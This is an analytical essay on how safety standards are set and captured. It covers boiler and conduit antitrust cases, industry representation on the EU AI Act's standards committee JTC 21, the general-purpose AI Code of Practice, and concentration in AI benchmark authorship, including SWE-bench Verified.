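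In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that when states face this kind of conflict, both may want an agreement, but power largely determines who gets the better deal. A powerful party can influence who takes part, move first, or change what the other side stands to gain. In the table, A could start building networks with X before the talks begin, and B's best option would then be to follow. A could also threaten to cancel other business worth 5 million dollars to B unless B accepts X. Agreeing on Y would then be worth only 5 million to B, so B would accept X, which is worth 6 million.

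Now suppose A and B agree that each will run an expensive safety test before it sells a product:

| | B tests | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A skips the test | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

A firm that skips the test saves money and reaches customers first. If both skip it, accidents damage the whole industry's reputation and each earns only 3 million dollars. Both firms are better off if both test than if both skip, but each earns 2 million more by skipping, whatever the other does. The agreement therefore needs an enforcer. If the enforcer catches a firm skipping the test with probability $q$ and imposes a penalty of $F$ million dollars, testing is more profitable only if $qF > 2$. With a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed 20 million dollars, which is more than either firm earns in any cell of the table.

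Firms that compete for years can also punish each other, for example by giving up testing for good once a rival has cheated. Let $\delta$ be the value today of a dollar of profit next year. Sticking to the agreement is then worthwhile if

$$\frac{6}{1-\delta} \geq 8 + \frac{3\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which means that $\delta$ must be at least 0.4. Most firms are patient enough for that. But if the cheating stays hidden for five years, the condition becomes $\delta^5 \geq 0.4$, and $\delta$ has to be at least 0.83. An established company may still meet this condition, while a start-up that could run out of money next year probably won't.

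The table leaves out people who neither make nor buy the product. Suppose a stricter test would cost each firm another million dollars and spare these people 10 million dollars of harm. The test would be well worth having, but neither firm has a reason to propose it, so even a perfectly enforced agreement between them would probably be too weak.

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal drew a similar distinction in *International 'Standards' and International Governance* (2001). Private bodies can often handle coordination standards, because firms want to follow them. Standards for externalities (harm that one party's activity does to others, such as pollution) are more likely to need governments, which can represent the people affected and enforce the rules. Many standards serve both purposes. If all customers accept the same safety test, a manufacturer doesn't have to run a different one for each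 customer, which saves money even for a firm that would prefer an easier test.

Mueller and Yoo accept that private AI standards don't bind anyone and that industry can capture the process. They argue that these standards should be compared with regulation as it exists rather than with an ideal regulator, citing the economist Harold Demsetz's warning against the "nirvana" fallacy. This is fair, since companies lobby legislatures too. But a voluntary safety standard doesn't by itself change the payoffs in the second table, so the case for private standards depends heavily on the government support that Mueller and Yoo also recommend.

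### Why a weak safety test can go unnoticed

If a phone uses the wrong error-correcting code, its maker finds out almost immediately because the phone can't connect to the network. A safety test, however, can be useless for years without anyone noticing. Suppose a defect causes an accident in one of every 100,000 devices per year. A laboratory that runs 1,000 devices for a year has a 99% chance of seeing no accident, and a company with 20,000 in use still has an 82% chance of seeing none in the first year. When an accident does happen, the company can blame the installer or the user.

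AI evaluations have a similar problem, because a dangerous model can get the same reassuring score on a bad test as a harmless model gets on a good one.

The uncertainty also helps companies that want a strict rule for commercial reasons. They can present their objection to a rival's product as a safety concern, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the concern is sincere. Two disputes that reached the US Supreme Court show how a company can do this within a standards body.

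### Hydrolevel and the boiler code

A boiler that runs low on water can overheat or explode, so boilers have a device that cuts off the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these cutoffs for decades when Hydrolevel entered it in the mid-1960s with a version that included a time delay. In early 1971, an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, switched from M&M to Hydrolevel.

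The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote the safety code for boilers, which 46 states had adopted. John James, a vice-president of M&M, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the code's rules for cutoffs. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes how he and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and decided to ask ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. James and Hardin helped draft the letter, wording it so that the answer would be no, and another M&M vice-president sent it.

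As was routine, ASME's staff secretary passed the letter to Hardin, who then answered a question he had helped to write. He treated his reply as "unofficial", so he didn't have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. The secretary signed it without checking its accuracy and sent it on ASME stationery. Hardin had written that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water stayed above a dangerous level. An installer can solve this by placing the cutoff a little higher, so that the fuel still stops in time, but M&M's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

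Hydrolevel heard about the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. ASME replied in June 1972 that the code didn't prohibit time delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of the first letter and added a warning that James, by then chairman of the subcommittee, had suggested. Customers remained reluctant to buy. After the Wall Street Journal reported on the affair in 1974, ASME investigated and concluded that its officials had behaved properly. It failed to discover James's part in the letter, which came out only when he testified before a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

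ASME argued that it wasn't responsible for what volunteers did in their own interest. The Supreme Court disagreed, ruling six to three that ASME was liable under antitrust law because Hardin had appeared to speak for it and because ASME's reputation made the letter damaging. The majority reasoned that if ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would be better off not knowing what its committees were doing.

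Justice Powell, dissenting, pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone. He thought it wrong to expose a non-profit body to triple damages over one fraudulent answer. ASME could have asked a second expert to check each reply, even though it couldn't have held a committee meeting about every letter. The Court noted that the case didn't involve a good-faith interpretation with reasonable support on safety grounds, so courts may well treat honest mistakes more leniently.

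M&M didn't need a large share of the committee to do this, and counting contributions would have shown only one question and one answer.

### Allied Tube and the packed meeting

Electrical wires in buildings often run through protective tubes called conduit. In 1978, Carlon, a division of Indian Head, asked the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) to allow plastic conduit in its electrical code. By 1982, 45 of the 51 US jurisdictions (the states and Washington, DC) had adopted that code, 26 of them unchanged. Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, had good reason to fear competition from cheaper plastic conduit.

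The NFPA barred any interest from holding more than a third of the seats on the expert panels that examined proposals, so that no one industry could dominate them. The panel for conduit first rejected Carlon's proposal, but approved it in December 1979 after more fact-finding and field demonstrations. The proposal then went to the full membership at the annual meeting in Boston in May 1980, where a simple majority of those present would decide.

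The Second Circuit's opinion in *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987) describes how Allied prepared for the NFPA's vote on a proposal to allow plastic conduit in its 1981 code. Allied got 155 people to join the NFPA and attend the meeting, including employees, sales agents and the wife of its national sales director. It spent more than 100,000 dollars on this, or roughly 650 dollars per voter. Other steel interests brought the number of recruits to 230. At the meeting, Allied gave its people a seating plan and boxed lunches, and group leaders with walkie-talkies told them how to vote. None of them spoke against the proposal. A motion to return the proposal to the panel passed by 394 votes to 390, which kept plastic conduit out of the code. If all 230 voted for the motion, everyone else opposed it by 390 votes to 164.

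Carlon appealed within the NFPA, whose board found that Allied had circumvented the rules without breaking them. A jury later awarded Carlon 3.8 million dollars in lost profits, before trebling. The trial judge set the verdict aside. US antitrust law generally doesn't apply to lobbying the government, and the judge reasoned that lobbying the NFPA was much the same because so many governments adopted its code. The appeals court restored the award, arguing that a private association isn't accountable to the public the way legislators are to voters.

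The Supreme Court upheld this result in 1988. *Developments in Antitrust and the First Amendment* (Calkins, 1988) explains that the Court limited its ruling to cases in which a party with an economic interest exercises decision-making power in a private association of market participants. Two dissenting justices complained that this left no workable boundary between protected lobbying and illegal conduct. Carlon got damages for the stigma of exclusion from the code, but not for sales it lost because governments wrote the code into law. Companies that ask a government for a rule are immune from antitrust liability for the harm the rule does to competitors, so nobody can claim damages for what may be the most harmful consequence of capturing a standard.

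The safety concern was real. Plastic conduit can give off toxic smoke in a fire, and the trial judge told the jury that there was an objective basis for worrying about it. Allied might even have won an honest debate about tall buildings. The 1984 code allowed plastic conduit only in buildings of less than three storeys. Plastic conduit has since become common, according to The Monopoly Problem's *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), an essay by the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp. Allied acted wrongly by bringing in voters who would have voted the same way whatever the evidence.

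Such lawsuits rarely succeed against an ordinary standard. Hovenkamp cites a case in which a refrigerator manufacturer challenged the rejection of its design. The court required the manufacturer to show either that it had been discriminated against relative to its competitors or that there had been conduct that was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable".

### Too weak or too strict

M&M and Allied both wanted rules that their competitors' products would fail. Whether a dominant firm prefers a strict or a weak standard depends largely on whether its rivals can afford to comply.

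Suppose a strict safety test would cost every firm 5 million dollars a year, and the dominant firm has 20 rivals that each earn 3 million a year. The test would drive all of them out of the market. If the dominant firm then picks up a third of their combined profit of 60 million, it gains 20 million and spends 5 million. But if each rival earns 8 million, they will all pay for the test and stay. The dominant firm would then spend 5 million a year and gain nothing, so it would prefer a weak test. Its choice does not depend on how many accidents the test would prevent in either case.

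Court cases probably make overly strict standards look more common than they are. A company that loses customers because of a standard usually knows what happened and has a reason to sue. People injured under a weak standard may never learn that a committee considered a better one. The Second Circuit cited a 1978 article in which Robert Hamilton warned that consumers, workers and small businesses may have too little say in private standards bodies. In the participation model, these same groups do not take part.

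### Liability, insurers and organised buyers

Weak safety standards can become less profitable if customers injured by a failed product can sue. In the safety game, both firms would test if expected damages exceeded $2 million. Triple damages for antitrust violations work in a similar way. A company that harms a competitor and has a one-in-three chance of losing in court would, on average, pay for the full harm. Damages deter less when victims can't prove what caused the harm, or when the company would go bankrupt long before it could pay.

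Insurers have a more direct interest in good tests, because an insurer that covers many manufacturers pays for accidents no matter which of them skipped the test. The Monopoly Problem notes that insurers often belong to standards bodies. They can therefore help write the standards their cover depends on.

Underwriters Laboratories is the classic example. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded it in Chicago in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who wanted to know which electrical products were likely to start fires. It tested products for manufacturers and later became one of the best-known safety certifiers in the US. Carlon attached an Underwriters Laboratories fact-finding report to the proposal for plastic conduit. This independent evidence may have helped persuade the expert panel, but it could not sway people who had come to Boston with instructions on how to vote.

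Having an insurer on the committee doesn't guarantee fairness either. Hardin, who wrote the letter against Hydrolevel's device, worked for the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Insurers also care only about losses they would have to cover. If an accident causes $10 billion in damage and the policy pays at most $100 million, the insurer bears 1% of the loss. For new risks, including many from AI, insurers may have too few past claims to know which tests predict accidents.

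Large buyers can make up for some of the public's absence because they have enough at stake to send people. Carlon asked for support from the NFPA's railroad and health care sections, an association of fire marshals, and the plastics industry. It is unclear how many of the 390 votes came from each group, but Carlon had planned to send only four people. Five more supporters would have defeated the motion.

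## Who sits on and drafts for the European AI standards committee

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets a loan. Their providers have to manage risks, use suitable data and make the systems accurate enough, but the Act rarely specifies which data are suitable or how accurate is enough. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards to fill in these details. Its members therefore have considerable influence over what the law means in practice.

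### From a request to a presumption of compliance

In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, both private organisations, for standards on ten aspects of AI. It amended the request in 2025 to match the final AI Act. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the texts in five working groups. CEN and CENELEC then invite public comments on each draft, and their 34 national members vote on the final version.

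The European Commission checks the approved standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. The presumption of compliance applies only after this citation. It covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, as the Commission noted in a draft of its request.

For most high-risk systems, the provider assesses compliance itself. A company can therefore help write a standard, apply it to its own product and declare the product compliant before any outsider has examined it. Regulators can still investigate later, but the law presumes that a product meeting the standard is compliant.

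The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards "form part of EU law". The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, cited this ruling when she opened an inquiry into the AI standards in September 2025. She added in her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that following a harmonised standard can in practice be the only way to show compliance. Few small firms can afford to develop another method and defend it alone.

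### How one company can take part several times

Experts join JTC 21 through a national standards body. A company with offices in several countries can join the body in each country by paying its membership fee. It can then sit on each body's "mirror committee", which agrees the national position. For example, a company with offices in Germany, France, Ireland and the Netherlands could propose the same clause in four mirror committees and then have four employees support it in a JTC 21 working group.

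For *Bias baked in* (January 2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people involved in European AI standards. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions, which looked like a consensus until it emerged that they all had "the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who used to follow JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen an expert defend a comment from a colleague in another country's delegation. Participants give only their name and country at meetings, so others may not notice the connection.

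Companies can also influence the committee through consultancies. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on it, and consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they represent. Some interviewees thought that large companies paid consultants to join national bodies in countries where the companies had no office. This is plausible but hard to verify, because the evidence would be in private contracts. At least two JTC 21 experts also worked for DIGITALEUROPE, a technology lobby group, which gives its member companies further representation.

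In the mirror committees that publish their membership, companies made up 56% of members in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. The UK has left the EU, but its standards body still takes part in CEN and CENELEC.

Microsoft employees regularly headed the German, UK and Irish delegations to JTC 21. A head of delegation has to present the position the national committee has agreed, so these employees could not simply vote as Microsoft wished. But a head usually has time to work on that position and can choose how firmly to defend it. One JTC 21 expert said that a delegate can support a proposal half-heartedly, or abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object.

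Microsoft also hosted the committee's plenary meeting in Dublin in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The Commission replied that the national body chooses the venue and that a university in Bath hosted the meeting between those two. The venue probably matters much less than who heads the delegations.

### What the count of 143 members can show

JTC 21 doesn't publish a membership list, so Corporate Europe Observatory made one. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who said they were involved in the committee, or whom other participants described as involved, and added a few names from conference pages and similar sources. They found 143 people:

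| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives came from European firms and nearly a quarter from US firms. Most European companies had only one person on the list, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four.

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence in EU politics, and its report clearly takes a side. But it explains its method and acknowledges that it couldn't confirm every person's membership. The larger problem is that its list of 143 names is incomplete. In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials put the membership at more than 200. If it was exactly 200 and all 143 names were correct, companies and consultancies, which accounted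 for 78 of the names, could have made up between 39% (78/200) and 67.5% (135/200) of the committee. Consultants may be overrepresented on the list because they look for clients on LinkedIn and civil servants generally don't, though the group saw no reason to assume that some kinds of members advertise their role more than others.

The European Commission has given two different impressions of the balance between industry and other groups on the committee. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry had a majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a March 2025 JTC 21 questionnaire, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

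Both can be roughly right if many consultants call themselves independent. On Corporate Europe Observatory's list, 89 of the 143 people (62%) did not work directly for a company. The questionnaire's results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check how many experts answered or who counted as independent.

Neither count shows who wrote the standards. The twelve people from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei made up 8% of the list. That is well below the 37% of 5G documents that three companies submitted to 3GPP, by ABI Research's count, but a list of names includes people who rarely attend. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the text. If two of those five worked for the same company, it would supply 40% of the writers, however small its share of the membership.

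To measure this, researchers would need JTC 21's contributions, minutes and comments. Current projects are confidential, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), and participants may not reveal who said what in a meeting. Even the internal membership list gives only the national body that appointed each expert, not their employer.

The Commission says it must refuse access to minutes and working documents because release would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also rejects applying the rules for its own expert groups to the committee, arguing that a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude AI providers, whose expertise the committee needs. This is a reasonable objection to a ban, but it doesn't explain why experts can't disclose their employers, since companies take part in 3GPP even though it names them.

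In April 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public has a right to minutes and lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). In November, she asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

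### Taking part without a vote

EU law gives four organisations a right to take part in standards work on behalf of groups that would otherwise struggle to attend. Small Business Standards (SBS) speaks for small firms, ANEC for consumers, ECOS for environmental groups, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) for workers. All four follow JTC 21, but none can vote on a standard.

They can try to persuade the national bodies that do vote, but at a CEN and CENELEC event in January 2026, ETUC (2026) pointed out that it didn't have 34 experts, one for each national member. ETUC can also submit a formal opinion on a draft, but it said this right had "limited teeth" and that it hardly used it.

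The EU covers much of the four organisations' costs. Its grants average about €1.65 million a year for SBS, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. This money pays for work on all kinds of standards, including AI. If a specialist costs €100,000 a year, ETUC's grant pays for fewer than four people. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting her members' feedback while attending the meetings was already a full-time job.

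Other organisations get less help. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels, and one from a non-profit waited nine months for access to documents.

Organisations without a vote can still influence the drafts. SBS provides the convenor of the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, whose standards are among the most important for the Act. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS seems mainly to monitor the work. Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference in the working groups, where experts try to reach consensus without a national vote.

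### The case for industry's role

The Commission argues that the standards need people who know how companies build AI systems, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. A committee of lawyers and campaigners might ask for a test that no laboratory can perform. These are good reasons for companies to be well represented, but they would apply equally if each company could send only one expert.

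CEN and CENELEC reply that they have done more than is customary to inform the public about AI standards. JTC 21 has its own website, and ETUC's newsletter about the committee's work has about 500 subscribers. In 2024, the committee's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, also published an overview of several dozen projects, a step he called highly unusual. The Commission adds that more civil society experts take part than in standards work for other safety laws. This may well be true, but JTC 21 also needs such experts more, because standards for lifts or toys rarely have to deal with discrimination.

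Companies' interests sometimes align with the public's. Hallensleben explained that global companies want European standards to be close to international ones so that they don't have to run a different compliance process in each market. But he noted that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements, which would weaken the standards.

### Processes or numerical limits

A standard could require that a recruitment system's error rates for men and women differ by no more than a fixed amount. It could also require the provider to look for such differences, consider what to do about them and document the decision.

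EN 18286, the first standard to gain legal effect, covers quality management, or how a provider organises and documents its work. Legislators are partly responsible for this choice, because Article 17 of the Act requires a quality management system, and a provider could not meet that requirement with an accuracy score.

Other parts of the Act leave more room for numerical limits. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable", and somebody has to decide how much bias or error that allows. Neither Corporate Europe Observatory nor the Commission mentions a numerical limit in any of the drafts. Hallensleben told the campaign group that standards bodies tend to focus on processes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, gave the example of a company that completes every required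 step for detecting bias and still causes harm.

An acceptable error rate for a system that sorts job applications may be far too high for one that controls a power station, so a single limit for both would be useless. The committee could instead set different limits for different uses. If it leaves the choice to each provider, the provider decides how much risk other people should bear.

The Commission uses a checklist that should lead to standards outsiders can verify. Under this checklist, standards should leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests should be reproducible, and requirements should concern the product rather than the provider's competence or resources. When officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

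### What comes from ISO and IEC

More than a third of the standards JTC 21 had in development were highly similar to ISO/IEC texts, according to its own overview. In December 2023, 35% of CEN's standards were adoptions of ISO standards, and 81% of CENELEC's were adoptions of IEC standards. Their agreements with ISO and IEC favour international standards where they fit European needs.

Most of these texts come from SC 42, the international AI subcommittee. It had 44 published standards and 48 in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify the editors of seven of the international standards relevant to JTC 21. Six of those editors, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM, represented companies. Organisations representing European consumers and workers have no automatic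 right to attend SC 42, so they may see a text only after others have settled its main concepts.

ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, is the best-documented case. A Microsoft employee edited it at SC 42 and also edited the related project at JTC 21. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as the quality management standard under the AI Act. Other experts objected that it dealt with organisations while the Act dealt with products.

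They also disagreed about the meaning of "risk". In ISO/IEC 42001 the word refers to risks to the organisation, but in the Act it refers to risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a cheaper training method saved a company €5 million but made its system reject more disabled applicants, the ISO definition would let the company weigh the savings against the likely damage to its business. The company would have to start with the harm to the applicants under the Act's definition.

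JTC 21 finally agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where the Act required. The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17, and the committee produced EN 18286 instead. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that large technology companies control the committee. The companies had the editor, a finished text and many delegates, but they didn't get the international standard adopted unchanged.

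The dispute nonetheless delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted such delays to keep the work at ISO and IEC. The interviewees offered no direct evidence, and sincere disagreement about what risk means could have caused an equally long delay.

### Late standards and later duties

The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed up the most important ones. According to CEN and CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, the quality management draft was then open for public comment, and the risk management draft was due to follow.

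Legislators also gave companies more time through the "AI Omnibus", an amendment to the Act that came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI in products such as medical devices and toys by a year, to 2 August 2028.

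Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* gives two reasons for the delay. Legislators did not expect the full set of standards until late 2026, and some countries were late in appointing the authorities and testing bodies that the Act requires. The people the rules are meant to protect have to wait up to 16 months longer as a result.

The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October 2026, almost three years and five months after the original request, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. In December, Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) described EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard for the Act. A provider that follows it is presumed to comply only with Article 17 and still has to show that it meets the requirements on risk management, data, human oversight and other matters.

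The amendment also makes harmonised standards more important for some products. If a product law already lets manufacturers assess their own products using harmonised standards, they don't have to hire an outside assessor just because they add high-risk AI, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. A weak standard for these products could go unchallenged until someone complains or is injured.

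### What the Commission can do about a bad draft

The Commission has some control at every stage, though it can't rewrite a draft. In its request, it sets out what the standards have to cover and requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on who takes part. Seven of its officials are registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21, where they can explain the Act and warn that a draft would fail the assessment.

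The Commission's main power is to refuse to cite a standard, and the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows that this power can have an effect even before a final vote. For some earlier standards, the Commission relied on assessments by Ernst & Young, which works for technology companies and has people in JTC 21. It uses its own staff for the AI Act, which removes that conflict of interest. After a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

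The Commission's threat to refuse a standard is weaker when time is short. If an inadequate standard arrived just before December 2027, the Commission would have to accept it, leave companies without a standard or ask legislators for another delay. Companies that would benefit from a weak standard might therefore gain simply by waiting.

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications", its own detailed rules for meeting the requirements, as an alternative to the standards. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It was also considering guidance to cover the gaps. Preparing a specification in parallel would make a refusal to accept the standards more credible, because companies would know that the Commission had an alternative. It would also take a lot of staff time, and officials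 would still need to ask companies how their systems work.

### How the Code of Practice differed

For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, the Act instead provides for a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can use to show compliance. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting and appointed outside chairs and vice-chairs, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and various academics. The process drew 430 written submissions, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest.

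Corporate Europe Observatory thought this process was at least as friendly to industry as JTC 21. Model developers had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend. The group predicted that developers would do most of the work, but it wrote this soon after the first draft appeared in November 2024, so its report offers little information about how the final text was written.

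The Commission also hired consultancies to support the drafting. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that campaigners including Corporate Europe Observatory were preparing a complaint to the Ombudsman about the consultancies' conflicts of interest. A consultancy that works for AI developers could influence the Code without appearing on any list of participants, much as consultants can at JTC 21.

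Like the quality management standard, the finished Code sets requirements for how companies organise themselves. One commitment requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking serious risks, according to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study published in October 2026 by DG CNECT, the Commission department responsible for digital policy. The study includes a detailed checklist for this commitment because its wording needed clarification.

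The Code was drafted much faster than the standards, and the duties for general-purpose models were not postponed. A company also couldn't gain extra votes by joining several national delegations, since there was no national vote. But the developers in the workshops included the companies with the most to lose from strict rules, and they could make their case to the chairs without their critics present.

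## Who makes the tests: benchmarks, model access and outside evaluators

AI benchmarks usually become standards without any committee. Researchers publish a benchmark and hope others will use it. If two or three large developers report their scores when they launch a model, the next developer more or less has to report one too, because customers may assume that a missing score is a bad one. Journalists and public dashboards rank models by the score. Buyers and officials can then use the same test, which is much easier than writing their own.

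The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, keeps a public dashboard meant to inform discussions of AI safety. CAIS explained in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it was adopting this coding test because models were nearing the ceiling of an older version and developers were shifting to the new one. CAIS, which sells no AI models, thus followed the developers' choice of test.

*The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks* (Deshmukh, 2026) cites a figure that 63.2% of the benchmarks highlighted in model releases are used by only one developer. A developer therefore has a lot of freedom to pick tests that suit its model. It may also submit a version of the model that suits the test. When Meta launched Llama 4, it submitted a specially optimised version to LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes, and the version it released to the public reportedly did worse.

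Less evidence exists on whether regulators copy particular benchmarks. Deshmukh points to COMPL-AI, a framework that turns broad legal obligations into technical tests, and worries that countries without their own evaluation bodies will rely on tests from American firms and universities. Studies in India have found that language models repeat stereotypes about caste and religion that Western fairness tests capture poorly, so a model could score very well on those tests and still be unfit to screen job applicants in India.

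### How concentrated the making of benchmarks is

*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) compares the companies that make models with the institutions that make benchmarks. The researchers took their model data from Stanford's Ecosystem Graph, with 418 models released between January 2018 and February 2025. They took their benchmark data from a registry kept by the company Evidently AI, which listed 248 benchmarks in June 2025. Of these, 134 met their criteria, including public data and code.

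The researchers then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find out where the benchmarks' authors worked. They gave it each author's name with the paper's title and year, and asked for the author's main institution and country. They used the answers to build a network of 2,402 benchmarks, authors and institutions, joined by 4,559 links.

They also gave each benchmark $b$ an "authority" score from its citations $c_b$ and its stars $s_b$ on GitHub, where programmers use stars to bookmark software:

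$$a_b = \log(1+c_b) + 0.25\,\log(1+s_b)$$

The institutions behind a benchmark share its score equally. Because the score uses logarithms of citations and stars, a benchmark with 1,000 of each scores only 2.9 times as high as one with ten of each. Raw attention may therefore be even more concentrated than the scores.

The leading institution held 31% of all authority, the top three held almost half, and the other 421 shared the rest. The researchers put the Gini coefficient at 0.89. By contrast, the most prolific model maker produced only 17% of models. The United States, China and the United Kingdom accounted for 83% of benchmarks.

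The network was also uneven. The researchers measured "betweenness", or how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. A person with high betweenness connects groups that would otherwise have little contact. The top 15% of nodes accounted for more than 80% of high-betweenness paths. Google had the most links of any institution, followed by Microsoft and Stanford.

Some of these numbers are inconsistent. A 31% share alone adds 961 (31 squared) to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, but Cebrian and colleagues report a total of only about 420 on the same scale. Their robustness checks start from a Gini coefficient of 0.675 instead of 0.89, and a chart gives 0.889 as the coefficient for countries. A few institutions probably do get most of the attention, but the 0.89 figure deserves little confidence.

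Even if the arithmetic is correct, an inferred network is a rough guide to influence. The language model may have guessed some employers wrongly. BIG-bench, a collection of tasks with hundreds of contributors, alone links to 18.8% of the network, but this shows only that many people took part, not who decided the scoring rules. Citations are also a poor measure of how much a test is used. Only three of the tests in HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, and none in the newer version of the Open LLM Leaderboard are among the top 20 by authority.

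The registry leaves out tests with private questions, such as DualChem, which may matter most for safety. Only 13 of the 134 eligible benchmarks explicitly cover fairness or bias, and four cover toxicity. The study is therefore much better evidence about academic prestige than about who decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. Google's charitable arm partly funded the work, though the researchers state that their funders had no role in it.

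To explore what causes concentration, Cebrian and colleagues simulated 10,000 evaluators arriving one after another. Each either publishes a new benchmark, with a small probability $\gamma$, or picks an existing benchmark $i$ with probability

$$P_i = \frac{A_i^{1.5}\,e^{-\beta O_i}}{\sum_j A_j^{1.5}\,e^{-\beta O_j}}$$

Here $A_i$ is the benchmark's accumulated authority, $O_i$ grows as people reuse it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly overuse deters evaluators. Suppose two benchmarks have authority of 100 and 25 and neither is overused. The larger one has 80% of the authority but attracts 89% of newcomers (1,000/1,125), so its lead keeps growing.

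When evaluators published almost no new benchmarks, a single benchmark came to dominate regardless of the penalty for overuse. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell below 2,000 once they published about one new benchmark per 10,000 arrivals, and changing the penalty made little difference. This threshold is hard to take literally, because a whole run at that rate adds about one benchmark on average, and an index below 2,000 requires at least six.

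New tests still plausibly do more to limit dominance than complaints about old ones. However, the simulation counts benchmarks, not their owners. If Google wrote every new benchmark, the simulation would show no dominant test even though Google would be dominant.

### SWE-bench and its self-appointed caretaker

SWE-bench, which academic researchers released in 2023, measures whether a model can fix real software bugs. Each task comes from a bug report on GitHub that a programmer has already resolved. The model receives the report and the code and writes a fix. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works without breaking anything else.

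OpenAI used SWE-bench to help judge whether a model had reached the "Medium" risk level for acting autonomously, but it found that some tasks were impossible, so a score could understate a model's ability. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each one. They rejected 68.3%, mostly because the description was too vague or the hidden tests would fail a correct solution.

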